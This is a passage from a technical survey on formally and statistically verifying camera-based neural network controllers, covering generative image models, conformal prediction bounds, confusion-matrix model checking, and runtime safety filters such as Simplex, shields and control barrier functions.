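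To identify false alarms, the program traces each reported collision back to the starting positions that could lead to it. It computes a new, narrower interval image for these positions and splits them further until it confirms the collision or rules it out. The method handles scenes with tens of thousands of edges. However, a network verifier must again bound the network's output over a range of images, which limits the size of the network.

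Interval images do not record how pixel values change together. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) keeps some of this information by dividing the image into objects that move separately. In an image of a cart balancing a pole, for example, the cart shifts sideways, and the pole both shifts and rotates. The system's state determines each movement. The method computes upper and lower limits on each pixel's value that are linear in the shift or the angle. It then combines the objects into one image and passes the limits through the controller and the equations of motion.

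The analysis must bound the image at every time step. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, each bound took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 seconds for the cart and pole, and 26 seconds for an arm with two joints. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps but became looser with time and with higher resolution. The braking car needs almost 50 steps to stop after the obstacle first comes into view. The method also requires a scene that separates cleanly into objects with known movements, so Estornell and colleagues consider it best suited to simulators.

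### Learning the image model from pictures

A real runway has skid marks, faded paint and changing light, which are hard to describe with geometry. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce the runway images. They used 10,000 pictures of a runway from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces images and a second network that learns to tell them from the training pictures.

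The generator has four inputs. Two are the aircraft's offset from the centre line and its heading. The other two, called latent variables, represent whatever varies at a fixed offset and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Katz and colleagues connected the generator's output to the perception network's input, so the verifier had to handle four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

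They divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells, used the verifier to compute the range of steering commands for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any offset if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts on the runway with a heading error of less than 10°, it reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the edges and pointing outwards, probably because it has no room left to turn.

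This analysis considers one step at a time and combines the most extreme command in a cell with the most extreme position, even if the two never occur together. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce the resulting error by adding the equations of motion to the joined network. They also unroll several steps of the loop into one larger network, which the verifier analyses as a whole.

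### Three image models for a braking car

Cai, Fan and Bak also introduced a benchmark similar to the braking example. A car in a driving simulator approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s and brakes at up to 7.9 m/s². Its camera takes 20 images a second, each 32 by 32 pixels. The verifier has to decide, for each of 10,000 cells of distance and speed, whether the car always stops in time. With a GAN as the image model, their method left 38.7% of the cells undecided.

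Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that the latent variables have no physical meaning, so the verifier must allow a wide range of values for them and ends up covering many images that the camera never produces. They remove these variables, leaving a network that returns exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. Its training gives extra weight to the pixels that most affect the controller and penalises generated images that lead to a different command from the original image.

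With the same verifier, the method gave bounds on how well the system met its requirement that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN. Within 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, it settled 92% of the starting states for a cart and pole, and 44% for a braking car. The proofs cover only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for the pole and two seconds for the car. The car starts 6 to 8 m from the obstacle at about 6 m/s, roughly cycling speed.

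A model with one image per state also cannot represent a change in the light. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep a latent variable but give it a physical meaning. In the braking benchmark it is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so a proof covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name. The proof allows the sun to jump between horizon and zenith between consecutive images, which is stricter than necessary but includes every realistic change.

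They also combined several kinds of analysis. The most productive was a backward analysis from the collision states, used to show that the car cannot reach them from the states where the forward analysis ended. The table shows the results for the 10,000 cells.

| Image model | Verification by | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
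| The same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Model with sun height, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all of the 1,825 undecided cells have not yet been analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Most of the collisions would have happened even with perfect perception, because according to the benchmark's equations, immediate full braking comes too late in just under a third of all the states.

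The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with this simpler network and only 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the original design's distance estimates were off by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for the simpler one. For now, developers may have to choose between a more accurate network and a more complete proof.

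### Are the real images in the model?

All these proofs cover only the images that the model can produce. If the real camera produces an image that the model cannot, the proofs remain valid but do not apply to the car.

Even a small difference between the modelled scene and the real one can make the car unsafe. Suppose the network is accurate for the 1.5 m wall, and a verifier has confirmed this for every distance. The car then meets a wall that is only 1.3 m high. From 35.2 m away, this wall covers 36 rows, the same as the 1.5 m wall at about 41 m. The network returns 41 m, and the car holds its speed because it brakes only below 40 m. At the next image it is 33.2 m away and can no longer stop in time with the weakest permitted brakes, even though the geometry, the network and the proof are all correct for the wall in the model.

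Katz and colleagues propose a *recall* measure to check how much the image model leaves out. For each training picture, an optimiser holds the offset and heading at the values where the picture was taken and searches the latent values for the most similar generated image. The distance between the two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. Recall is the share of training pictures for which this distance is within a chosen limit.

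They tried the measure on two generators. One almost always drew the gap between two centre-line dashes and hardly ever a dash. Its recall was clearly lower, so the measure detects this kind of omission. They also excluded extreme latent values from the proof because these often gave images with artefacts. This had little effect on recall. The exclusion is reasonable, but removing images makes a proof easier, and without a recall check a developer could remove difficult images that do occur.

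Recall has two weaknesses. The first is that a distance of 1 can mean either that one pixel has changed from white to black or that all 128 pixels have changed by about 9% of the brightness range, and a network may react very differently to the two. The second, more serious weakness is that recall can detect something missing from the generator's output only if the pictures show it. Katz and colleagues took their pictures from one 200 m stretch of a simulated runway and leave other weather and times of day to future work. If no picture shows rain, glare or a vehicle on the runway, a generator that cannot produce them can still have perfect recall.

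High recall is also not quite enough for a proof, because the matching images are only similar, not identical. The gap would close if the verifier also covered every image within the chosen distance of a generated one, but the differences between images are still large. Given the right distance and sun height, the colour model of Akinwande and colleagues differs from the simulator's image by about 30 steps out of 255 for a typical pixel, while robustness proofs for vision networks often allow only one or two. Akinwande and colleagues accept that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera.

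Developers can add missing conditions one at a time. For example, they could make rain another latent variable, but they would then have more images to verify. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts with a model of perfect sensing and adds noise learned from real data, treating mild effects such as blur separately from severe ones such as lost laser reflections. Unknown objects are harder to add because nobody can define a variable for something they have not thought of.

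Some evidence suggests that results from simulated scenes carry over to real ones. In a study that Habeeb and colleagues cite, 93.3% of runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track, and 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. This supports using such models to find faults, but one failure in every 15 runs that were safe in simulation is far too many for a safety guarantee.

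### When an image model is worth the effort

Engineers still need data when they use an image model, because they have to show that whole images are realistic. For a small colour picture, that means 3,072 numbers, whereas a perception contract only requires them to show that the network's estimates, such as one distance, are good enough. The guarantee for the real machine is semi-formal in both cases, but the contract usually relies on the simpler assumption. Whenever developers retrain the network, they must also repeat the proof that uses the image model, which may take hundreds of GPU-hours, but they don't have to repeat the proof that uses the contract.

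Modelling the camera and the scene seems worthwhile in a few situations. One is when a controller turns images directly into commands, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing controller does. Such a controller never estimates a distance or an offset, so there is no estimate for a contract to restrict.

Another is a network that makes occasional large errors. The automated landings described earlier succeeded in good light despite errors that broke the contract. An image model reproduces these errors where they occur and can show whether the aircraft recovers from them.

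Modelling the camera and the scene works best where people control the scene. A warehouse operator can fix the lighting, print the markers to a known size and keep other objects out of the robot's lane. This limits the possible images, and the operator can check much of what the model assumes with a measuring tape and a light meter. On a public road, an image model is more useful for finding dangerous cases in advance than for supporting a safety claim, which is better based on a contract tested on real pictures.

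## Bounding perception error from data

With both perception contracts and image models, someone still has to show from recordings how wrong the real camera and network are. The contract for the braking car allows distance overestimates of up to 4.7 m. Testers can compare thousands of estimates with the true distances, but those past errors do not by themselves bound the next one.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a list of measured perception errors into a bound that holds for a new case with a chosen probability. The main alternative is to count how often the network makes each kind of error and use a program to calculate how these errors affect the whole control loop.

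### A bound from 999 approaches

Suppose testers drive the car towards stopped obstacles 999 times, on roads and days drawn at random from the operating domain, and measure the true distance with a laser scanner. For each approach, they record the largest amount by which an estimate exceeded the true distance. Statisticians call this a nonconformity score, or score for short.

The testers sort the 999 scores and pick the 990th smallest, say 4.2 m. The largest overestimate in the next approach is then at most 4.2 m with probability at least 99%. Since the car tolerates 4.7 m, the next approach is safe with probability at least 99%.

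The proof is to rank the next approach's score together with the 999 recorded scores, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the next approach from the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It is therefore among the 990 smallest with probability 990/1,000, and in that case it cannot exceed the 990th smallest recorded score.

For n recorded runs and an acceptable failure probability α, the bound is the score with rank

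⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, add that the method wastes very little. If the scores vary continuously, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 99.1% here.

The argument assumes that the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the network, the camera or how the errors are distributed. Independent draws from the same conditions are exchangeable. The testers have to keep their calibration data separate from the network's training set, because a network usually does better on images it was trained on, so scores on those images would not be exchangeable with scores on new ones.

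Lindemann and colleagues show how a controller can use the bound. A simulated robot must come within 0.6 of two places whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. The planner subtracts the bound from 0.6 and aims to come within the remaining distance of the measured positions. The bound was meant to hold in 95% of cases. Over 500 repetitions at each calibration size, the sensor error stayed within the bound in 96.3% of cases with 100 samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

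Testers are free to choose the score, and there is no general rule for choosing it well. The largest overestimate is rather strict for the car, because it also counts a harmless error at 60 m. One remedy is to divide each error by a typical error for the same situation before taking the maximum, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do in *When Environments Shift* for the predicted positions of other road users. Because the car keeps braking once it has started, a better score for it is the true distance at which the estimate first falls below 40 m. If the tenth smallest of the 999 recorded distances is above 33.3 m, the next approach at 20 m/s is safe with probability at least 99%, however wrong the other estimates were.

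### What the 99% refers to

The probability is an average over calibration sets. If many teams each recorded their own 999 approaches and computed their own bound, on average at least 99% of next approaches would stay within the bound, but a team whose recordings happened to have unusually small errors would get a bound that is too low. For continuous scores, the share of new approaches that a team's bound covers follows a Beta(990, 10) distribution, so about one team in twenty would get a bound that more than 1.6% of new approaches exceed. With only 99 approaches per team, the average coverage is still 99%, but about one team in twenty would get a bound that more than 3% of new approaches exceed.

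This matters when the bound decides whether a car may go on the road. The method limits to 1% the chance that a network both passes the test and exceeds 4.7 m on its next approach. A network that passes can still exceed 4.7 m in more than 1% of approaches. For example, one that does so in 2% of approaches has about one chance in 200 of passing. A developer who tries 200 such versions, each on fresh recordings, has a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

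Choosing a higher-ranked score as the bound gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set collected. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) derives the required rank from the binomial distribution. For the car, the testers would use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th, and could then say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of new approaches stay within their bound. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs about 15,000 approaches to give a finite bound at the same levels.

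The 99% is also an average over conditions. If one approach in twenty is in fog and all the failures happen there, the failure rate in fog is 20%. No method can give a guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions, but if the list of conditions is short, the testers can calibrate separately for each. For fog, that means collecting another 999 approaches in fog.

### Single images and whole approaches

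Scoring every image separately supplies dozens of data points per approach, but the error rate per image does not determine the chance of a large error during an approach. Suppose the error stays within 4.7 m in 99% of images. Three seconds of driving produce 30 images, and adding up the probabilities shows that the chance of at least one larger error is at most 30%. The chance would be 26% if the errors were independent, and could be as low as 1% if they all occurred in the same few approaches.

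To get down to 1% for the 30 images in this way, the testers would need a failure probability of one in 3,000 per image, and therefore at least 2,999 calibration images, each from a different approach. Thirty images of the same white lorry resemble each other far more than they resemble images from the next approach, so images pooled from several approaches are not exchangeable. If the testers scored whole approaches instead, they would need only 99 approaches for the same 1%.

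A related mistake, which is easy to miss, is to split the data by image instead of by approach. If a developer shuffles 30,000 images from 1,000 approaches, calibrates the bound on one half and checks it on the other, nearly every approach will have images in both halves. The result will look excellent, but it provides little evidence that the bound will hold on a new approach.

The rank in the formula cannot exceed n, the number of approaches, so n must be at least (1 − α)/α. At the 99% level, 98 approaches give no finite bound, and with 99 the bound is the largest score. For a failure probability of one in a million, the testers need at least 999,999 approaches, which would take almost two years at one a minute, day and night. With that minimum number, the bound is again the largest score, so a single outlier can determine it.

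A fleet may well need such a target, because even rare failures add up over many cars. After a breach, the car may still avoid a collision by braking in time on the next image, but conformal prediction accounts for this only if the score does.

### Confusion matrices and model checking

The second route keeps the time steps separate and models how the errors combine. It is the probabilistic analysis mentioned earlier, in which measured error frequencies stand in for the camera and the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, work it out for TaxiNet, with five ranges for the aircraft's offset and three for its heading. The counts from the 11,108 images form a table called a confusion matrix. This is the one for the heading:

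| True heading | Images | Network reports left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The size of the network no longer matters, and developers usually have such tables already. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, uses these percentages to calculate the probability that the aircraft exceeds its limits of 8 m for the offset or 35° for the heading.

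A hand calculation from the published figures gives the modelled aircraft about a 1% chance of failing within two steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 27%, estimation errors make the controller turn right, mostly because the network mistakes the heading for a left one. This leaves the aircraft right of the centre line and heading right. From there, errors cause a second right turn with probability 3.7%, which takes the aircraft past the 35° limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the 1%. The mirror-image path, with two left turns, adds almost nothing to this chance because the network recognises a heading to the left so reliably.

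PRISM sums over all such paths, which takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. In the same study, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on the network's internal activity. If the check rejects an image as suspicious, the system takes another. About 82% of the images passed, and 76% of the headings from these were correct, compared with 70% without the check. The modelled aircraft also failed less often.

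A tool called FACT can propagate confidence intervals for the percentages through the model, but it could not get beyond four steps within two hours. The interval analysis also leaves out every transition that does not appear in the data. For example, the table has a zero because none of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the report "right", but a true rate of up to about 0.14% is also compatible with the data. Leaving out such transitions weakens a safety claim, because rare gross errors are the most likely to cause an accident.

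The model also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so the true probability of a second wrong turn may be well above 3.7%. Scoring whole runs avoids this problem because the score already includes the effect of any dependence between errors within a run. With the confusion matrix, however, developers can change the controller and recalculate without driving again.

Mitra and colleagues mention a refinement for object detectors that uses separate error rates for different distances. That would suit the braking car, whose network presumably misses more obstacles at 50 m than at 20 m. They also describe PACTI, a tool that starts from a minimum probability of safety for the whole system and computes how good the confusion matrix has to be.

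### Acting on a set of possible states

A conformal bound on a distance gives an interval. For a classifier, the same method gives a set of categories that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses such sets to restrict what a taxiing robot may do.

The method starts from a shield that assumes perfect perception. In each of 15 states, this shield permits an action only if, with the best possible behaviour afterwards, the probability of failure within the next five steps stays below a limit λ. The network returns a set of possible states, and the conformal shield permits only actions that the first shield allows in every one of them. For example, if the set contains both "heading left" and "heading straight", a left turn must be allowed in both states.

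The test used a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. Of 5,500 camera images, 60% were used for training and 15% for calibration. A model checker evaluated runs of up to 30 steps, using a confusion matrix that lists how often each *set* occurs. Larger sets made failures rarer, but the robot got stuck more often because it had no permitted action. At 95% coverage, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that uses only the network's top prediction. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

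The paper's theorem guarantees less than the method's name suggests. It applies only if perception is perfect and the robot never gets stuck, and it bounds the probability of failure over n steps by 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting tested, that bound is 96% over 30 steps, which is too high to be of much use. The coverage also holds per image rather than over a whole run. If errors were independent, sets with 95% coverage would all contain the true state in only 21% of 30-step runs.

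Scarbro and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee holds when perception is imperfect, because their calibration images come from a robot that moves at random, whereas a shielded robot visits different places. They suggest collecting new images from the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but have not studied whether this works.

### Sampling the starting states only

A proof can also use statistics for only the part that has good data. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, argue that developers can often sample where a vehicle starts, but can hardly sample every effect of light and surroundings on an image. They therefore treat the starting point statistically and assume the worst case for the effects on the image.

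The method trains a generator of camera images, much like the one Katz and colleagues used for a runway. For each of 2,000 sampled starting states, the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for a given number of steps, whatever values the generator's latent variables take. If it succeeds for a share s of N starting states, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of safety for a new starting state is at least

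s − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

With 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the subtraction is 3 percentage points, so the result cannot exceed 97% even if every proof succeeds. An exact binomial calculation would give 99.85% in that case, so a better formula would help more than additional data.

Ma and colleagues also train the controller so that these proofs succeed more often, focusing on the starting states that are hardest to verify. In simulated taxiing, simulated lane following and lane following with a physical one-tenth-scale car, this gave a considerably higher guaranteed probability than three existing training methods.

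The result depends on the assumption that, for every state and environment, some setting of the generator's latent variables produces an image within a fixed distance of the real one. No test in the paper establishes this. The model car experiment had 400 hand-labelled photographs for adapting a generator trained in simulation, and the generator's images are greyscale and measure 8 by 16 pixels. The probability in the final statement covers only the starting state. It does not account for the chance that the generator is wrong, which seems much larger than 3%.

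### Checking whether an error model fits a new place

A confusion matrix from one airport may be wrong at another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure the probability that an old error model still applies.

One method divides the state space into small tiles and records the estimates that perception returns in each. For each error, it stores an interval that contains the true rate with high confidence, rather than a single percentage. A model checker then uses the most harmful rates in these intervals to calculate a lower bound on the probability of success.

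For the new environment, they collect fresh recordings and calculate, for each tile, the probability given these recordings that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. The final statement combines a confidence level with a lower bound on the probability of success, such as "with 70% confidence, the system succeeds with probability at least 69%". Wider intervals raise the confidence but reduce the lower bound.

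In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The guaranteed probability of success from the starting point was 69%, although the vehicle practically always arrived in simulation. Part of this gap comes from the width of the tiles. In a side experiment, halving their width raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 99.98%.

The check on new environments gave confidences between 0.65 and 0.78 for four sets of recordings from the original environment, and 0.00 for ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates. Those ten were easy to distinguish, because the vehicle's success rate had fallen from 100% to about 50% in the mildest and 2.5% in the worst. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not say for certain whether those counted as different. The experiment therefore does not show whether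 the method would detect a smaller but still important shift, such as one that raises a car's failure rate from 1% to 3%.

The overall confidence is also the median over all tiles, because tiles with few recordings would otherwise lower it. This would be risky for the braking car. Its contract is tight only around 35 m, and the median over all distances can be high even if the network has become useless in that range. The paper's theorem covers a more cautious version, which uses the worst tile instead of the median.

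### Distribution shift

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the recorded ones. If the testers made their 999 approaches between May and September, the 99% bound applies to the next approach in September but not to the first one in November. If the sun is low in a tenth of the November approaches and the network breaks the contract in 30% of those, the overall failure rate rises from 1% to 3.9%. The calibration data would not show this increase.

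Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes. If fog made up 5% of the recorded approaches but 20% of those in use, the testers can give each foggy approach four times its normal weight when they determine the bound. Lindemann and colleagues call this weighted conformal prediction. The method requires knowing the ratio between old and new frequencies, and it cannot help with a condition missing from the recordings, because there is no data to reweight.

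Robust conformal prediction gives a bound that holds under any unknown change in conditions up to a chosen size. One measure of size is the total variation distance, roughly the share of approaches that would have to be replaced to turn the old conditions into the new ones. If the testers allow for a shift of 0.5%, they must aim for 99.5% coverage on the old data to keep 99% on the new, so they take the 995th smallest of the 999 scores. At 0.9% they need the largest score, and above 0.9% there is no finite bound. A 99% guarantee therefore cannot hold if even one approach in a hundred is of a new and arbitrarily bad kind. Other distance measures count a slight change to every approach as a small shift, but the testers still have to choose the size of the shift to allow for, and they cannot determine it from data collected under the old conditions.

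Rahaman and colleagues first reduce the shift, then use a robust bound to account for what remains. Their planner steers a vehicle among others whose behaviour depends on an observable quantity, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial calibration data for the density the vehicle currently observes, so the bound only has to cover the difference between artificial and real data. In simulation, this led to fewer safety violations than a bound calibrated once. For the braking car, the observable quantity could be visibility in fog, and the guarantee would then depend on how well the generator imitates fog.

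A controller can also cause the shift. Suppose the measured bound is 6 m, so the makers raise the braking threshold from 40 to 42 m. The car now brakes earlier, its nose dips earlier, and the camera sees the obstacle from a different angle at each distance. The 999 scores were measured with the old threshold, so the 6 m bound may not hold with the new one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out this flaw in earlier work that built conformal bounds into controllers. That work concerns errors in a learned model of motion, but the problem is the same. The paper proposes changing the controller in small steps, calculating how much each step can increase the error, and keeping the increase within a set limit. For the car, it may be simpler to repeat the 999 approaches with the new threshold.

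### Adaptive bounds and the next run

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the target after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the makers' target long-run error rate, αₜ is the rate used to compute the current bound, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. αₜ falls after a miss, which widens the next bound, and rises slightly after each success.

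Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state the guarantee precisely. After T cases, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α and α₁ at 1% and γ at 0.05, this is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 approaches. During the first 20 approaches it is more than 100 points, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

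This result holds for any data, even data chosen by an opponent, because the rule can follow a miss with infinite bounds, which no error can exceed. With the same settings, a single miss at the start lowers αₜ from 0.01 to −0.0395, and each success adds back 0.0005. The rule therefore returns an infinite bound for the next 79 approaches, and the car would have to creep along or hand over to its driver. Those approaches all count as successes, which keeps the error rate low in any weather, even though the bounds give the car no information about its perception error.

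The rule also requires measuring the error of each estimate afterwards. A car that has stopped in front of an obstacle could calculate this error from its wheel speeds and a short-range sensor. A collision would also reveal the error, but widening the bound would then be too late to prevent it. Rahaman and colleagues object more generally that adaptive methods guarantee an average over time and do not ensure safety at each moment. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft safety guarantee.

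The adjustment seems to help in practice. In simulation, it determined when a car should switch from its normal controller to a more cautious learned one. Compared with a fixed switching threshold, it reduced the number of steps per run that the learned safety score rated as unsafe from 4.8 to 1.7 out of about 600 when steering was unpredictable. In a harder navigation task, the number fell from 140 to between 20 and 54 out of 1,000, depending on α. These counts rely on the learned score, which can itself be wrong about what is dangerous.

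The standard rule makes the same adjustment whether a bound is missed by a centimetre or by 20 m, a flaw that Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call severity-blindness in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. They multiply the error term by a factor that grows with the damage, so a serious violation widens the bounds much more than a harmless one. They prove limits on both the long-run frequency of violations and their average severity. This suits a system that can recover from violations, such as a lane-keeping system that drifts 10 cm too far and then corrects itself, but the braking car's first serious violation may be the collision.

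## Fallback controllers and safety filters at run time

With a 99% bound on the camera's error, the car may still brake too late in up to one approach in a hundred. A runtime override can catch some of these cases. If the override is simple enough to verify, its proof can cover the whole system, however complicated the component it monitors. But an override protects much better against bad driving decisions than against bad perception, because it also needs accurate information about where the obstacle is.

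### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car, in which the learner drives and the instructor has a second steering wheel and brake. The design has four elements:

- The *advanced controller* drives in normal operation. It may be a large neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
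- The *fallback controller* is simple enough to verify. In the braking example, it brakes fully until the car stands still.
- The *monitor* checks the car's state and the advanced controller's next command every 0.1 s.
- The *switching rule* determines when the fallback takes over and when it hands control back.

The monitor and the fallback must keep running even if the rest of the software crashes. In *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, De Niz (2022) therefore places the verified part in protected memory with guaranteed processor time, so that a fault or attack in the unverified part cannot disable it.

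Researchers still build on Simplex, which is more than twenty years old. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the runtime layer of a plan for machines that incorporate large AI models.

### Switching early enough

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that switching to the fallback controller only when the advanced controller is about to cause a collision can be too late. At 20 m/s, a monitor that predicts 0.1 s ahead does not detect a collision until the car is 2 m from the obstacle. Predicting 1 s ahead moves the switch to 20 m, but a car with the weakest permitted brakes needs 33.3 m to stop.

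The monitor must check whether the fallback could still prevent a collision after the next command. Miller and colleagues call a set of states recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the fallback, started from any state in the set, keeps the system inside it. The monitor lets a command through only if the next state is in the recoverable set, and otherwise uses the fallback.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the recoverable set, and each next state is also in the set, either because the monitor has checked it (if the advanced controller acts) or by the definition of the set (if the fallback acts).

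For the car, the invariant d > v²/2b from the braking proof is a recoverable set. A command is therefore acceptable if the distance to the obstacle exceeds the distance covered in the next 0.1 s plus the stopping distance at the new speed. At 20 m/s this gives:

| Proposed command | Acceptable if the obstacle is more than |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 36.0 m away |
| Hold the speed | 35.3 m away |
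| Brake at 3 m/s² | 34.3 m away |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m away |

This rule is safe but may be stricter than necessary. If the fallback can only brake, the monitor intervenes even when the advanced controller would have steered around the obstacle at the last moment. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the advanced controller is safe on its own but never gets to act under this rule.

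### Shields

A shield removes unsafe commands and lets the advanced controller choose among the rest. When the obstacle is 35 m away, a shield for the car forbids accelerating or holding speed, but the advanced controller may still choose between gentle and full braking. At 34 m, the shield allows only full braking.

To build a shield, a program starts with all states in which no collision has happened. It deletes each state from which every command might lead to a collision or a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. A command is safe if it is certain to lead to a state that remains.

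These states are safe under *some* strategy, which need not be a particular fallback. If the car can steer, a shield may therefore let it get closer than 33.3 m, as long as it can still swerve. Miller and colleagues point out that building a shield means solving a game against the environment, which requires a model of the plant and can take a lot of computation.

### Control barrier functions

Shields suit a short list of commands, whereas acceleration and steering vary continuously. For these, engineers often use a control barrier function. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, like the barrier certificates described earlier, but the command u is still open. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that u has to satisfy:

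ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh for a positive constant k. Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−kt), so h may approach zero but never reaches it.

A safety filter passes on the advanced controller's command if that command meets the safety condition. Otherwise, it substitutes, of the commands that meet the condition, the one with the smallest squared difference from the original. For many machines, a computer can solve this small optimisation problem hundreds of times a second.

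For the braking car, h can again be d − v²/2b. If the command is the acceleration a, then ḣ = −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

With b = 6 m/s², k = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows the car to accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 60 m away. At 53.3 m, the car may no longer accelerate. If it were still travelling at 20 m/s at 43.3 m, it would have to brake at 3 m/s² or more. With a larger k, the filter intervenes later and more harshly. With k = 10, the car may hold its speed until 35.3 m, the same threshold as in the original braking rule.

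Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is positive, so the filter always finds a permitted command. This is harder to ensure for other machines. A Segway, for instance, has to roll forward a little before it can lean back and slow down, so near a wall there may be no safe command left.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, solve this with a backup controller that balances the Segway. The filter calculates the path the Segway would take over the next second under this controller. It permits only commands after which that path stays safe and ends in a small region where the backup controller can keep the Segway indefinitely. The method combines a filter with a recoverable set.

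### Computed and learned switching rules in tests

Musau and colleagues tested Simplex on a one-tenth-scale racing car, in simulation and on hardware. Every 0.05 s, a program takes the advanced controller's command and computes boxes that contain all positions the car could reach within one second if the command stayed the same. The program has 25 ms for this and uses any time left over to make the boxes smaller. If a box touches a wall, a traffic cone or the predicted path of another car, the fallback controller takes over. The advanced controller regains control only after 30 consecutive safe commands, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

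Three advanced controllers were each run in simulation 60 times for a minute, first without Simplex and then with it. A neural network that steers by camera images collided in 41 runs without Simplex and in 12 with it. For a controller that follows a fixed path, the number fell from 34 to zero. For one that steers towards the largest gap, it rose from 6 to 10, and all ten collisions happened at the lowest speed.

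The fallback was a slow, cautious version of the gap-following controller, and nobody had verified it. The proof about the recoverable set requires a verified fallback, so it did not apply here, and collisions occurred in the earlier experiments. Looking further ahead eliminated them in later experiments, but the fallback was then in control much more of the time.

Miller and colleagues instead trained a neural network to decide when to switch controllers. During training, the network received one point for each step on which it used the advanced controller and a large penalty for a safety violation. They calculated how large this penalty must be so that no amount of later reward can make up for a violation. With their settings, the penalty is about 1,500 points for a 400-step run.

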